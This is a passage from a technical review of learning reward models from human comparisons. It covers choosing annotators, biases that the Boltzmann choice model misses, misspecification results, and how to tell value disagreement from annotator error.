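| No vaccine | 50% | 30% | 20% | 5.0 |

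Freedman and colleagues ran each method 25 times for 1,000 steps on this one problem. The policy that chose arms at random and never tested earned slightly more than ATS but never learned which vaccine was best. The fixed schedules identified the best vaccine but ran many more tests. Only ATS both identified it and earned a high reward.

The learner's stated objective in a HUB is discounted reward, and ATS earned less of it than random choice did. A random arm earns 6.1 per step on average and Vaccine A earns 7.5, so ATS must have given up about a fifth of the possible reward. At a discount factor of 0.99, using the first 21 steps only for tests would lose that much. A planner that is optimal on average over its initial belief can still do badly on a particular problem, and the study tests only one. The purpose of a trial is to identify the best vaccine, so the objective should reward that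 directly.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that the random policy earned more because it avoided high testing costs, but the testing costs in the simulation are tiny. They estimate real costs of $1.20 for a symptom survey, $42 for an antigen test and $62 for a PCR test, and say they multiplied these by 0.05, which would give 0.06, 2.1 and 3.1. The listed values are 0.006, 0.21 and 0.31, which correspond to a factor of 0.005. At those prices, even a PCR test costs only about a twentieth of the 6 units that the learner loses by not treating a patient in that step. Counting that loss, all three tests cost nearly the same, so the simulation barely tests the trade-off between cheap and accurate annotators. With a factor of 0.05, a PCR test would cost about 1.5 times as much as a survey, again counting the loss.

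The listed β values have the scale problem described earlier. They fit a gap of 1 between the best and worst outcomes, but the gap here is 7.5. Dividing them by 7.5, as the paper's formula requires, gives 0.048, 0.18 and 0.34. The table shows how often each test would pick the better of two symptoms.

| Test | No symptoms or cough, listed β | No symptoms or cough, corrected β | Cough or fever, listed β | Cough or fever, corrected β |
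|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 86% | 56% | 71% | 53% |
| Antigen | 99.9% | 71% | 96% | 61% |
| PCR | over 99.99% | 84% | 99.8% | 70% |

If the simulation used the listed values with these utilities, one antigen or PCR test was usually enough to rank two symptoms. With the corrected values, reaching 95% confidence about cough and fever would take about 14 PCR tests. The learner's problem would then be harder, and the choice of test would matter more.

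The learner also needs little from the tests. Vaccine A leaves more patients without symptoms and fewer with a fever than the alternatives do, so it is best under any utilities that rank no symptoms above a cough and a cough above a fever. A doctor could supply that ranking before the trial begins, and the learner could find how often each vaccine leads to each outcome by vaccinating people and recording their symptoms. The comparisons are artificial too, since a PCR test detects infection but the simulation uses it to judge whether a cough is better than a fever.

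### Scaling to neural reward models

ATS works with a list of possible states, and the list grows very quickly. If each utility can take ten values and each arm's probabilities come in steps of 20%, three items and three arms give about 9.3 million states, and a fourth item raises this to about 1.8 billion. POMCPOW can work with a random sample of states, but the sample must include some that are close to the true state. Freedman and colleagues kept the problems small so that errors in approximating the reward would not obscure the effect of choosing annotators. Their largest is the vaccine problem, which has five times as many states as the conference problem.

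A reward model for a language model scores any text rather than a fixed list of items. Its utilities depend on the weights of a neural network, so the learner would need a belief about those weights. Freedman and colleagues suggest two ways to approximate that belief. The first is an ensemble, a set of reward models that are each treated as one hypothesis. After every answer, the learner would raise the probability of the models under which that answer was likely. If all the models share a mistake, changing their probabilities would not correct it, so the learner would have to retrain them from time to time. The second is the Laplace approximation, which fits one model and centres a bell curve on its weights. The curve is narrow in directions where the answers have determined the weights well and wide elsewhere.

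Either approach is easier when only the last layer of the network is treated as uncertain. *Active Reward Modeling* applies Fisher information to that layer to choose which comparisons to label, but not which annotators to ask, and reports good results with little computation on several open language models. Liu and colleagues' method, which chooses both, makes the same simplification, so the inference half of the problem is already partly solved.

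The planning half is harder. In the conference example, the learner can work out the best action under any belief by comparing three averages. With a language model, it would have to retrain the model on a revised reward and measure how much the responses improved. A planner that simulates thousands of possible answers before each question could not do this, so it would need a quick estimate of how a change in the reward model affects the trained system. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that in their tasks, learning the utilities is harder than acting on them, while fine-tuning a language model also requires a difficult search over possible behaviour. They propose combining ATS with methods that group similar states together or plan in larger steps.

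The cost of asking would also have to change. In a HUB, each question uses up a step in which the learner could have acted, and this accounts for most of the cost in both case studies. Language model annotators usually label in large batches and can work while the deployed system serves users, so their main cost is their pay. A developer who collects labels before release also cares about the quality of the final model, not the reward earned during collection. The greedy rule of Barnett and colleagues, with a price added for each annotator, is closer to this situation than the full HUB. Freedman and colleagues suggest that their framework could guide simpler rules of this kind at larger scales. They caution, however, that estimates of β may reflect annotators' backgrounds as well as their skill, a problem discussed in the section on differing values.

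## Human errors that the Boltzmann model does not describe

Most of the methods above, from the pooled reward model to ATS, interpret answers with the same formula, P(A over B) = σ(βΔ). The formula relies on four assumptions about mistakes, all of which people regularly violate. It assumes that mistakes are random, so the better item is always the more likely choice, and that they are independent from one answer to the next. It also assumes that they are symmetric, so it makes no difference which item comes first or which of the two is better, and that their probability depends only on the reward gap.

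### Length, order, ignorance and shared misconceptions

Annotators can favour a longer reply even when the extra text doesn't improve it, so their choices don't depend only on the gap in quality between replies. *JudgmentBench* (2026) tested the effect of length on legal texts, where the better text was usually also the longer one. For 300 pairs, the researchers regenerated the worse text to make it the longer one and asked annotators to judge again. Annotators had preferred the better text more often than the 50% expected by chance, and the researchers estimate that about 66% of that excess was associated with length. The effect of length isn't always large. In the dataset that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, chosen replies averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites studies of other features, in which people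 judged assertive replies to be more factual than they were and preferred replies that agreed with them.

A bias like this can be impossible to detect from the data. Suppose an annotator with β = 1 compares a short reply with a long one whose reward is 1 lower, but unconsciously gives the long one a bonus of 2. They pick the long reply 73% of the time, exactly as if its reward were 1 higher. An annotator who adds a bonus to every item according to its length follows the Boltzmann formula exactly, with the sum of reward and bonus in place of the reward. The calibration test that Bai and colleagues ran on their reward model would not detect such a bias.

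An annotator's choice can depend on the order in which the items appear, which the Boltzmann model ignores. Suppose an annotator with β = 1 adds 0.5 to the value of whichever item comes first. When the items' true values differ by 1, they pick the better item 82% of the time if it is first and 62% if it is second. Random ordering almost removes the problem, because the average is 72%, compared with 73% without the bias. But if the developer always shows the new model's reply first, the learner overestimates that model's advantage by 0.5 in every comparison.

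Missing information makes people's mistakes systematic. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping hides a cheaper, fuller one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. Similarly, an annotator who stops reading before the last paragraph will make the same mistake on every reply whose error is in that paragraph.

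When annotators share a misconception, their errors are not independent. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) use an example from psychology in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. People read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice, and decide whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If a learner treats each answer as independent evidence at 4 to 1, nine people who make this mistake give it odds of about 262,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer. If all nine are repeating one misconception, the last eight answers add no evidence.

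Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, point out that one person's mistakes may also come in runs, because energy and motivation change during a session. They argue that models of feedback should be personal, contextual and dynamic. For example, a novice and an expert can judge different things, and a doctor may check an AI system's output more carefully than someone using a phone assistant. Their position paper contains no experiments, and it lists 18 research questions but does not propose a replacement for the formula. They also review B-Pref, a benchmark that simulates annotators who err systematically, skip some comparisons or give more weight to what they saw last. They welcome the benchmark but note that its designers did not base these behaviours on human data or on research into cognitive biases.

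### An annotator who is wrong 80% of the time

Suppose an annotator compares accurate replies with fluent but false ones, and picks the false one 80% of the time. For one such pair, the learner assumes that β = 1 and that the gap is 1.39, which gives an 80% chance of picking the better reply under the formula. It starts with even odds on which reply is better. Each answer then multiplies the odds that the picked reply is better by four. The table shows a typical record.

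| Answers | Votes for the false reply | Odds that the false reply is better | Probability that the accurate reply is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 4 | 64 to 1 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 8 | 4,096 to 1 | 0.02% |
| 20 | 16 | about 17 million to 1 | 0.000006% |

Estimating β from the answers doesn't help, because they determine only the product βΔ, where Δ is the accurate reply's lead over the other. Here that product is about −1.39. If β cannot be negative, Δ must be, so the learner ranks the inaccurate reply higher. If the learner already knows from test questions which replies are accurate, the best-fitting non-negative β is zero. It then ignores the answers, even though reversing them would make them as informative as those of someone who is right 80% of the time.

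Freedman and colleagues restrict β to zero or above in ATS. Their query bounds require a positive β and a gap, but these conditions guarantee better-than-chance answers only from people who follow the Boltzmann formula.

These errors harm a selector more when the annotator is usually good. Suppose every gap is 1 and 30% of the pairs contain fluent but false replies. Ann is right on 90% of the ordinary pairs but only 20% of the misleading ones, while Ben is right on 70% of both. The selector estimated β from ordinary test questions, as 2.2 for Ann and 0.85 for Ben, so it sends every pair to Ann.

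When Ann answers five times on a misleading pair, typically four of the answers are wrong, which leaves the learner with odds of 729 to 1 against the truth. The learner then asks about other pairs instead. Bringing the odds back to even would take about 20 answers from Ben. If the selector had asked only Ben from the start, the majority of 15 answers would have been right 95% of the time. ATS has the same weakness, because it asks only when an answer might change its decision, and at these odds it predicts that none will.

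A selector makes the problem worse if it updates β by comparing answers with its learned rewards. The table covers the case where those rewards rank the ordinary pairs correctly and the misleading pairs in the wrong order.

| Annotator | True accuracy | Agreement with the learned rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 69% | 87% |
| Ben | 70% | 58% |

Ben is slightly more accurate overall, but the selector sees him as barely better than a guesser.

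### How wrong the model can be

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied whether small errors in the model of a person can ruin the learned reward, as the large error in the example does. They proved theorems about people who demonstrate a task, and measured the model's error by KL divergence, which is zero when the model predicts the person's behaviour exactly.

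Hong and colleagues' first theorem shows that a small error in the model of a person can cause a large error in the learned reward. However small the permitted model error, and whatever demonstrations the learner has seen, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by less than that amount in every situation, but for whom the squared error in the learned reward is more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs this person by changing their behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset. In one illustration, the person becomes a billion times more likely to choose actions in a tiny range around the observed one, but only if the reward parameter is below 0.001. Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely.

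The second theorem rules them out by assuming that the log of each choice probability is strongly concave in the reward parameters, so it curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most 2/c times the KL divergence, so a better model of people gives a tighter bound.

For comparisons, the bend is the Fisher information from the earlier section, β²σ(1 − σ), which shrinks as the gap grows. With β = 1, the multiplier 2/c is about 44 if gaps never exceed 3 and about 6,000 if they reach 8. For the annotator who is wrong 80% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.83, so even with gaps limited to 3, the bound on the squared error is 37. The actual squared error is 7.7, and the limit on gaps already keeps it below about 19. The theorem gives a useful bound when errors are small, but here its bound is too loose to add anything to that limit.

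Hong and colleagues also ran experiments in small grid worlds, where they simulated people who were short-sighted or underestimated how often chance would push them off course. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, they recorded ten real players and trained a program to imitate their combined behaviour. The players misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed they were good pilots would infer the wrong position for the landing pad. The error in the inferred position fell as the learner's model of the player moved from a near-perfect pilot towards the imitation. But the reward to be inferred was a single number, and the researchers knew its true value, whereas a developer who wants to model annotators' mistakes usually doesn't know the true reward.

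Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors a learner can tolerate when it has unlimited data. A learner that assumes Boltzmann choices still finds the best behaviour if and only if the person takes the best action in each situation more often than any other. To rank all behaviours correctly, the learner needs the person to be Boltzmann-rational and can be wrong only about β.

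In the conference problem, suppose application papers are worth 6, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1, which makes ICML a slightly better recommendation than ICLR. An annotator with β = 1 reads carefully 80% of the time and clicks at random the other 20%. They still pick the better type more often than not, so the learner ranks the three types correctly. But if it estimates the gaps from comparisons of neighbouring types without accounting for the random clicks, it gets 0.78 and 2.05 instead of 1 and 4. The first estimate is more than a third of the second, so the learner recommends ICLR.

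Under Skalse and Abate's standard, a tiny error in ranking counts as much as a total reversal. They also prove that, by this standard, the learner fails if it is wrong about how much people discount the future or what their actions lead to. This result matters more for judging a robot's next move than for comparing two finished texts.

The study of choice sets tested what happens when the learner is wrong about a person's options. Simulated people picked the best path available to them through grid worlds with patches of lava, and a robot inferred their reward from an incorrect list of the paths they could have taken. Freedman, Shah and Dragan measured regret, the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that had the right list. The median regret was zero for each of the five kinds of error they tested. The harmful kind occurred when the robot's list included a better path that the person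 couldn't take and left out some of the bad ones they could. The person's choice could then be the worst on the robot's list. If someone took the route with less lava because the only alternative was worse, the robot might conclude that they wanted to walk through lava.

Mean regret for this kind of error was 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the list had the same extra options but left nothing out. A few disastrous runs account for most of the higher figure. The worst had a regret of 24.7, and the standard error over the 24 runs is about 1.3. The researchers recommend assuming that people had many options. The list can be wrong even in a comparison, where both options are on the screen, because an annotator who skipped the last paragraph of each text was choosing between two shorter texts.

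Systematic errors can also help the learner if it understands them. In a driving simulation by Chan and colleagues, the learner had to work out which of four sets of preferences a driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever their preferences, and the learner gained only 0.004 nats of information out of a possible 1.39. Drivers who planned three steps ahead swerved past the car in front if they valued speed enough and merged behind it otherwise. A learner that knew their planning horizon gained 0.70 nats from their behaviour. In the simpler simulations, a learner that assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness still did better than one that used the Boltzmann model. However, a learner that sees only an annotator's answers isn't told what the annotator's biases are.

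### The case for keeping the formula

Freedman and colleagues think the Boltzmann model probably works well in practice because it predicts more mistakes on closer comparisons. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) offers some direct evidence for this prediction. Ten people judged pairs of replies, then judged them again three days later without seeing their first answers. They preferred the same reply again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". If we ignore ties and treat the two answers as independent, these rates correspond to βΔ of about 1.7 and 0.9.

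This supports the shape of the curve, but repetition measures only random error. Someone who always picks the longer reply would be perfectly consistent.

The model's practical success has a similar limitation, because developers usually measure it by asking people which outputs they prefer. If the evaluators share the annotators' taste for length, a system that learns to write longer replies will look better even if it is not. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which controlling for length reduced the gains in human preference. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that, in both short and long cases, clinical answers that did better in pairwise comparisons tended to do worse on safety-critical criteria.

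A better argument for the Boltzmann model is that the obvious alternative, assuming people always choose the best option, is worse. Skalse and Abate prove that a learner making this assumption tolerates no errors in its model, whereas one using the Boltzmann model tolerates any pattern of mistakes in which people still choose the best option more often than any other. This condition may often hold for everyday replies. It is least likely to hold where annotators lack the knowledge to judge, which is also where choosing the right annotator matters most.

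### Lowering β on suspect answers

Horter and colleagues keep the formula but give each answer its own β. A language model acts as a judge and estimates D, the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the answer. They then set

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, an answer with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98 and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02.

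Suppose three biased annotators pick the wrong reply and a fourth annotator picks the right one. With a fixed β, the learner's first adjustment to the rewards favours the wrong reply by three to one. With the new values, it favours the right reply by about 18 to one. D depends on the chosen reply as well as the question, so an annotator who avoids the trap in the Linda problem keeps a high β.

The main test used a dataset of questions designed to provoke 29 kinds of bias. Horter and colleagues generated the labels themselves instead of collecting them from people, marking the biased option as preferred three times out of four. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on these labels.

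| Model | Correct answers on 2,900 test questions |
|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% |
| Trained with β fixed at 1 | 1.8% |
| Trained with a β for each answer | 67.6% |

The gain over the fixed β is very large partly because no fixed value could have worked. A constant β only rescales the rewards, so the learner still follows the majority, which was wrong by design. Values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did about as badly. With equal numbers of biased and unbiased labels, the fixed β scored 47.9% and the new method scored 82.7%.

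The method depends heavily on the judge. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four on which it was close to guessing. After calibration on 20 labelled examples of each bias, the judge identified the more biased of two replies 82% of the time, while only 25% of the training labels were right. Training directly on the judge's choices would therefore be an obvious alternative, but the comparison includes only fixed and random values of β. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much the simulated human answers contributed.

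This β also stays above zero, so the method can discount a biased answer but never reverse it. If all four annotators in the example had fallen for the trap, the learner would still have moved towards the wrong reply, only more slowly. The judge may also share the annotators' misconceptions, since language models learn from human writing.

### Learning what kind of mistakes people make

Another approach is to model the mistakes themselves. In Lunar Lander, for instance, a learner could estimate both how strong players think gravity is and what they are trying to do. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work in which learning people's beliefs about physics improved the inferred reward. A 2019 study by Rohin Shah and others tried to learn biases without specifying their type, using demonstrations of several similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. Chan and colleagues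 describe the method's benefit over the Boltzmann model as very limited, which Shah and colleagues attributed to the brittleness of their neural network.

For comparisons, the simplest error model adds a term for length,

P(A over B) = σ(βΔ + c × difference in length),

and discards that term once the model has been fitted. But longer answers are sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that two methods of removing the influence of length lowered overall accuracy, and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer reply. The learner has no way to tell from the comparisons which part of the preference for length is a mistake.

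Some mistakes disappear as people gain experience. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, analyse an observer who tries to infer someone's reward while that person, such as a film fan trying out genres, is still discovering it. The observer sees the person's choices but not how much they enjoyed them. The paper is purely theoretical and compares two kinds of learner.

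If the observer knows only that the person's average loss from bad choices shrinks to zero, it can learn to pick nearly as well as they do by copying their last choice, but it can't learn how they value the alternatives. For example, someone who picks thrillers every night may like only thrillers or like every genre equally.

The observer can learn more from someone who chooses by the Boltzmann formula and whose estimates of the rewards converge on the truth. The observer counts how often the person picks each option and uses the known β to convert those shares into rewards. If the person's total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the observer's average error shrinks at about the same rate as the person's, so four times as many choices roughly halve it. The guarantee is weaker when the person rarely picks some options, because the observer then has little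 data on them.

For example, suppose a new annotator compares options whose rewards differ by 3, guesses at random on the first 100 comparisons, and then judges with β = 1. The learner infers a gap of 2.3 after 1,000 answers and 2.9 after 10,000. The effect of the early mistakes shrinks, though discarding the first 100 answers would remove it sooner. But the theorem assumes that the person ends up with the right reward. Film fans find out whether they enjoyed the film, whereas annotators who prefer fluent falsehoods may never learn that they were wrong. Their estimates can converge on the wrong reward, in which case the learner's will too.

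### Why choices alone cannot separate bias from reward

All these repairs need outside information about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this is unavoidable. They describe a person as a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, so we could not rule out any reward even if we knew exactly what the person does in every situation.

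The table applies this to comparisons, using the annotator who picks the false reply 80% of the time. Each row gives an explanation that predicts exactly that rate. The gap is the accurate reply's lead over the false one, and the bonus is an unintended advantage given to fluent replies.

| Explanation | Gap | β | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the fluent reply and judges without bias | −1.39 | 1 | 0 |
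| Prefers the accurate reply but is misled by fluency | 1 | 1 | 2.39 |
| Prefers the accurate reply but tends to pick what they like less | 1.39 | −1 | 0 |
| Has no preference and clicks on fluent replies out of habit | 0 | 1 | 1.39 |

If reward and bias are both weighted sums of the same features, an annotator's answers depend only on the total weight of each feature. Any division of that weight between reward and bias fits the answers equally well, so collecting more pairs doesn't separate the two.

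Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation also fails, where the simplest explanation is the one whose reward and planner can be described by the shortest computer program. The simplest explanations include one in which the person wants nothing and acts by reflex, and one in which they want exactly whatever they do. A sensible account of someone's goals and biases is more complicated than either. For every sensible account, there is also one of about the same complexity in which the person has the opposite reward and pursues it backwards. An AI system that acted on the wrong explanation could do at least half as badly as the worst possible choice.

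The argument about simplicity is partly informal, because a program's length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that "reasonable" languages exist, a term nobody has defined precisely. The ambiguity itself doesn't depend on the choice of language.

They conclude that a learner can't rely on observation alone and also needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people want or which of their choices are mistakes. The Boltzmann model already contains some, since it rules out negative β and treats every consistent preference as part of the reward. Test questions add the assumption that their author's answers are right. Horter and colleagues' method adds the judge's idea of what counts as a bias, and they acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's explicit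 feedback risks paternalism.

People often agree about which of their choices were mistakes, which can help a developer identify errors. An annotator could judge a pair of replies, read a fact-check of both, and judge the pair again. If they switch to the accurate reply, the developer has reason to treat the first answer as an error. This still assumes that the informed answer is the one that counts, which most annotators would probably accept.

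## Disagreement over values mistaken for lack of expertise

A learner can also make the opposite mistake and treat a genuine preference as an error. Most of the methods above assume that all annotators share one reward, so they count anyone who consistently wants something different as a poor judge.

Suppose ten annotators compare pairs of accurate replies to health questions, where one reply is blunt and the other adds reassurance. Nine annotators pick the blunt reply 90% of the time, and the tenth picks the reassuring one 90% of the time. If we set β to 1 for the nine, the fitted gap, which all ten share, is 2.2 in favour of the blunt reply. Matching the tenth annotator's answers would take a β of −1, but the model doesn't allow negative values. The best fit for the tenth annotator is therefore β = 0, or slightly more if a prior pulls estimates toward the average. This makes them look like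 someone who chooses at random, although they are as consistent as the other nine.

At β = 0, this person's answers have no effect on the estimated rewards. Pooling would at least have reflected that 18% of the answers favoured reassurance. The person's answers also carry no information under the model, so the greedy rule, the D-optimal algorithm and ATS would all stop selecting this person, and there would be no new answers to correct the estimate of β.

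Partial dissent has a milder effect. If only 30% of the pairs are about tone, and the tenth annotator agrees with the others 90% of the time on the rest, their overall agreement is 66%. With equal gaps, a single β fitted to this annotator is 0.3. A selector would then score their answers about drug doses as less than a quarter as informative as anyone else's, even though those answers are just as accurate.

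Some methods go further and count the dissenter's vote for the other side. Crowd-BT would give the tenth annotator an η near 0.1 and treat each of that annotator's votes for reassurance as evidence for bluntness. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1, and a weight below one half reverses the reported preference. New methods still commonly assume a shared reward. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026), for instance, learns one reward together with each worker's competence under the Boltzmann model.

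### Telling dissent from error

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous answers cannot show why annotators disagree. In the example, 82% of answers favour the blunt reply, and two answers from randomly chosen annotators differ 29.5% of the time. Both figures would be the same if all ten people preferred bluntness and made mistakes 18% of the time, or if people had no preference in 36% of cases and chose at random because the form required an answer.

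Asking the same person twice separates lasting dissent from random error. In the example, people contradict themselves 18% of the time, but if everyone made mistakes at the same rate, the figure would be 29.5%. Saravanan and colleagues show that the difference between these rates, here 11.5 percentage points, is exactly half the variance between annotators' average answers (counting one reply as +1 and the other as −1). Detecting the coin-flippers requires a "no preference" option. The researchers tested these results only on synthetic data built to match the theory.

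A difference between the two rates doesn't prove that people's values differ. If half the annotators are right 98% of the time and the other half 66% of the time, the average is again 82% and the difference is 5 points, even though everyone shares one reward. Looking at each person separately and adding questions with known answers is more useful.

| Annotator | Sides with the majority on tone | Repeats own answer | Right on factual questions |
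|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Prefers reassurance | 10% | 82% | 90% |
| Misread the instructions and picks the worse reply | 10% | 82% | 10% |

About ten repeated pairs are enough to distinguish 82% from 50% by two standard errors, provided that people don't remember their first answers. But consistent answers show only that someone isn't guessing. Someone who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" while others take it to mean "emotionally supportive" is also consistent, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) say in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that consistency checks alone cannot detect this difference.

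Inconsistent scores are also ambiguous, because people may have no preference to report. Someone who scores greetings at random may still judge medical advice carefully. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people in PRISM who had scored the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. In 20% of 683 pairs of such scores, the two differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

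Removing inconsistent annotators can change the majority's judgement as well as reduce noise. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the more consistent half of the annotators rated content 13 points more harmful on average, and filtering out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased toward permissive judgements. Another possible explanation is that people who rate almost everything near 100 have little room to contradict themselves. In that case, filtering would disproportionately keep strict raters, whether or not they were more careful.

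Factual questions work best for testing expertise when they cover the same subject as the disputed pairs. They help less when a judgement mixes facts and values. For example, how prominently a reply should warn about a rare side effect depends on both how rare the effect is and how much weight a reader gives to small risks. Two pharmacists with perfect scores on a test of side-effect rates could still disagree about the warning.

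A third sign is that dissenters agree with each other on new queries. Chance errors would not produce a stable cluster, but a shared misconception would, as with the annotators who all preferred fluent replies. The test also doesn't work for the tenth annotator, who has nobody to agree with. Even where a minority is larger, most datasets have too few answers per item to reveal it. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) analysed hate-speech data with three annotators per post, where a two-to-one split might reflect a real difference or one person misreading the post.

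### Estimating competence within groups

Some methods estimate reliability and values together. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) assumes that each group of annotators has its own correct label for every item. An annotator either gives their group's label or "spams", which means answering from personal habit regardless of the item. Competence is the probability of not spamming, so the method measures each person against their own group rather than the whole pool.

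In a simulation, 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, labelled 500 items, with five labels per item. Across runs with different amounts of spam and disagreement, NUTMEG's estimates of annotator competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an older method that assumes one right label per item. NUTMEG also recovered most of the minority's labels on divisive items, where the other methods increasingly returned the majority's.

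Recovering a minority's labels takes many more labels per item when the minority is small. When the minority made up 30% of the annotators, five labels per item were enough to recover its labels with 92% accuracy. At 10%, even 15 labels were not enough. Random assignment probably explains most of this. With five labels per item and a 30% minority, about 17% of items get no label from the minority, and with 15 labels and a 10% minority, about 21% get none. Sending every item to at least one minority annotator would close these gaps with far fewer labels. This is a reason to choose annotators deliberately, separate from differences in their β.

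The results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues grouped annotators by gender, age, race or education and trained models to predict how each group would label new text. NUTMEG's labels led to better predictions of politeness than the alternatives did, but made no significant difference for offensiveness. The method also needs each annotator's group as input. If the person who prefers reassurance belongs to a demographic group that doesn't share that preference, NUTMEG will still treat their answers as spam.

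### How ordinary training combines different preferences

Developers who don't model annotators individually still combine the annotators' preferences by a definite rule. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when "hidden context" varies across the data. Hidden context is anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the day of the week or the instructions the annotator received.

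They prove that, with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, the usual Bradley–Terry fit, like DPO, ranks items by their average probability of winning against the alternatives, known as the Borda count. This is because the best fit matches each item's average predicted win rate to its actual one, apart from a small correction for regularisation that doesn't change the order. An item with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate, so scores and actual win rates give the same ranking.

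The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that Borda count, an old voting rule, can reject an option that beats every other option head-to-head. Suppose three people rank three replies A, B, C, and two people rank them B, C, A. Reply A beats each of the others by three votes to two, for an average win rate of 60%. Reply B loses to A but beats C unanimously, for an average of 70%, so the reward model puts B first.

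The rule also leaves out how much people care. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of reward when a reply mentions the grants and 20% gain 20, mentioning them raises the average reward by 3.2. But 80% of the comparisons go against the grants, so training makes the chatbot mention them less. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average reward from such comparisons. In their model people always pick what they prefer, so a gain of 20 and a gain of 0.1 lead to the same choices.

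Pooling at least counts every answer equally, whereas a method that estimates reliability by agreement starts from something like a pooled vote and then gives less weight to the annotators who disagreed with the result. Annotators may also learn how their answers are used. Under Borda count, they can sometimes gain influence by misreporting their preferences, and if their work depends on agreement scores, they have a reason to guess what the majority will say.

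Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of rewards for each response instead of one number. They tested it on Anthropic's comparisons, where some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The text explained 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data and 53% for the two combined, so the method detected the conflict without labels for the two objectives. They then scored each response by the low end of its range. On prompts designed to extract harmful answers, one version of the method reduced how often the reward model preferred the harmful response from 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The other version reduced the harmful preferences to 20%. The method doesn't need to know which annotator made each comparison, but without that information it can't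 tell whether a wide range comes from different values or from careless answers.

### A reward model for each person

If a dataset records who gave each answer, the learner can fit a separate reward function for each person. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) builds on low-rank reward modelling (LoRe), which learns a small number of shared reward functions and describes each person by a list of weights on them. The system proposes several responses, a jury of these personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule such as instant runoff picks the winner. When values change, developers fit weights for new people and keep the shared functions fixed.

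Freedman notes that the length of a person's weight vector acts as β, while its direction determines how they rank responses. In the example of the ten annotators, if the nine have a weight of 2.2 on bluntness, the tenth has −2.2 and a guesser has zero, so the dissenter no longer looks like the guesser.

Length is still an imperfect measure of skill. The answers determine only the product of β and the gap, so a person who is merely indifferent looks unreliable. Direction is also an imperfect measure of values, because annotators who miss factual errors get a lower weight on accuracy, as do those who notice the errors but don't mind them. A model with one shared reward treats unusual values as errors. If each person has a separate reward instead, the model can mistake errors for values. The jury method also leaves out length, so an annotator who answers almost at random, and whose estimated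 direction is therefore mostly noise, gets the same vote as a careful one.

Freedman tested the pipeline on simulated annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with hand-specified weights on six moral dimensions such as care, loyalty and purity. With 20 comparisons per annotator, the estimated rewards ordered 86% to 91% of response pairs the same way as the true rewards. The simulation gave the learner the right six dimensions and each response's exact position on them, which a real system would have to learn. The voting rule mattered most for mixed juries. All four rules picked the same winner in seven of nine cases when the jurors came from one century, but in only one of three cases when they came from all three centuries.

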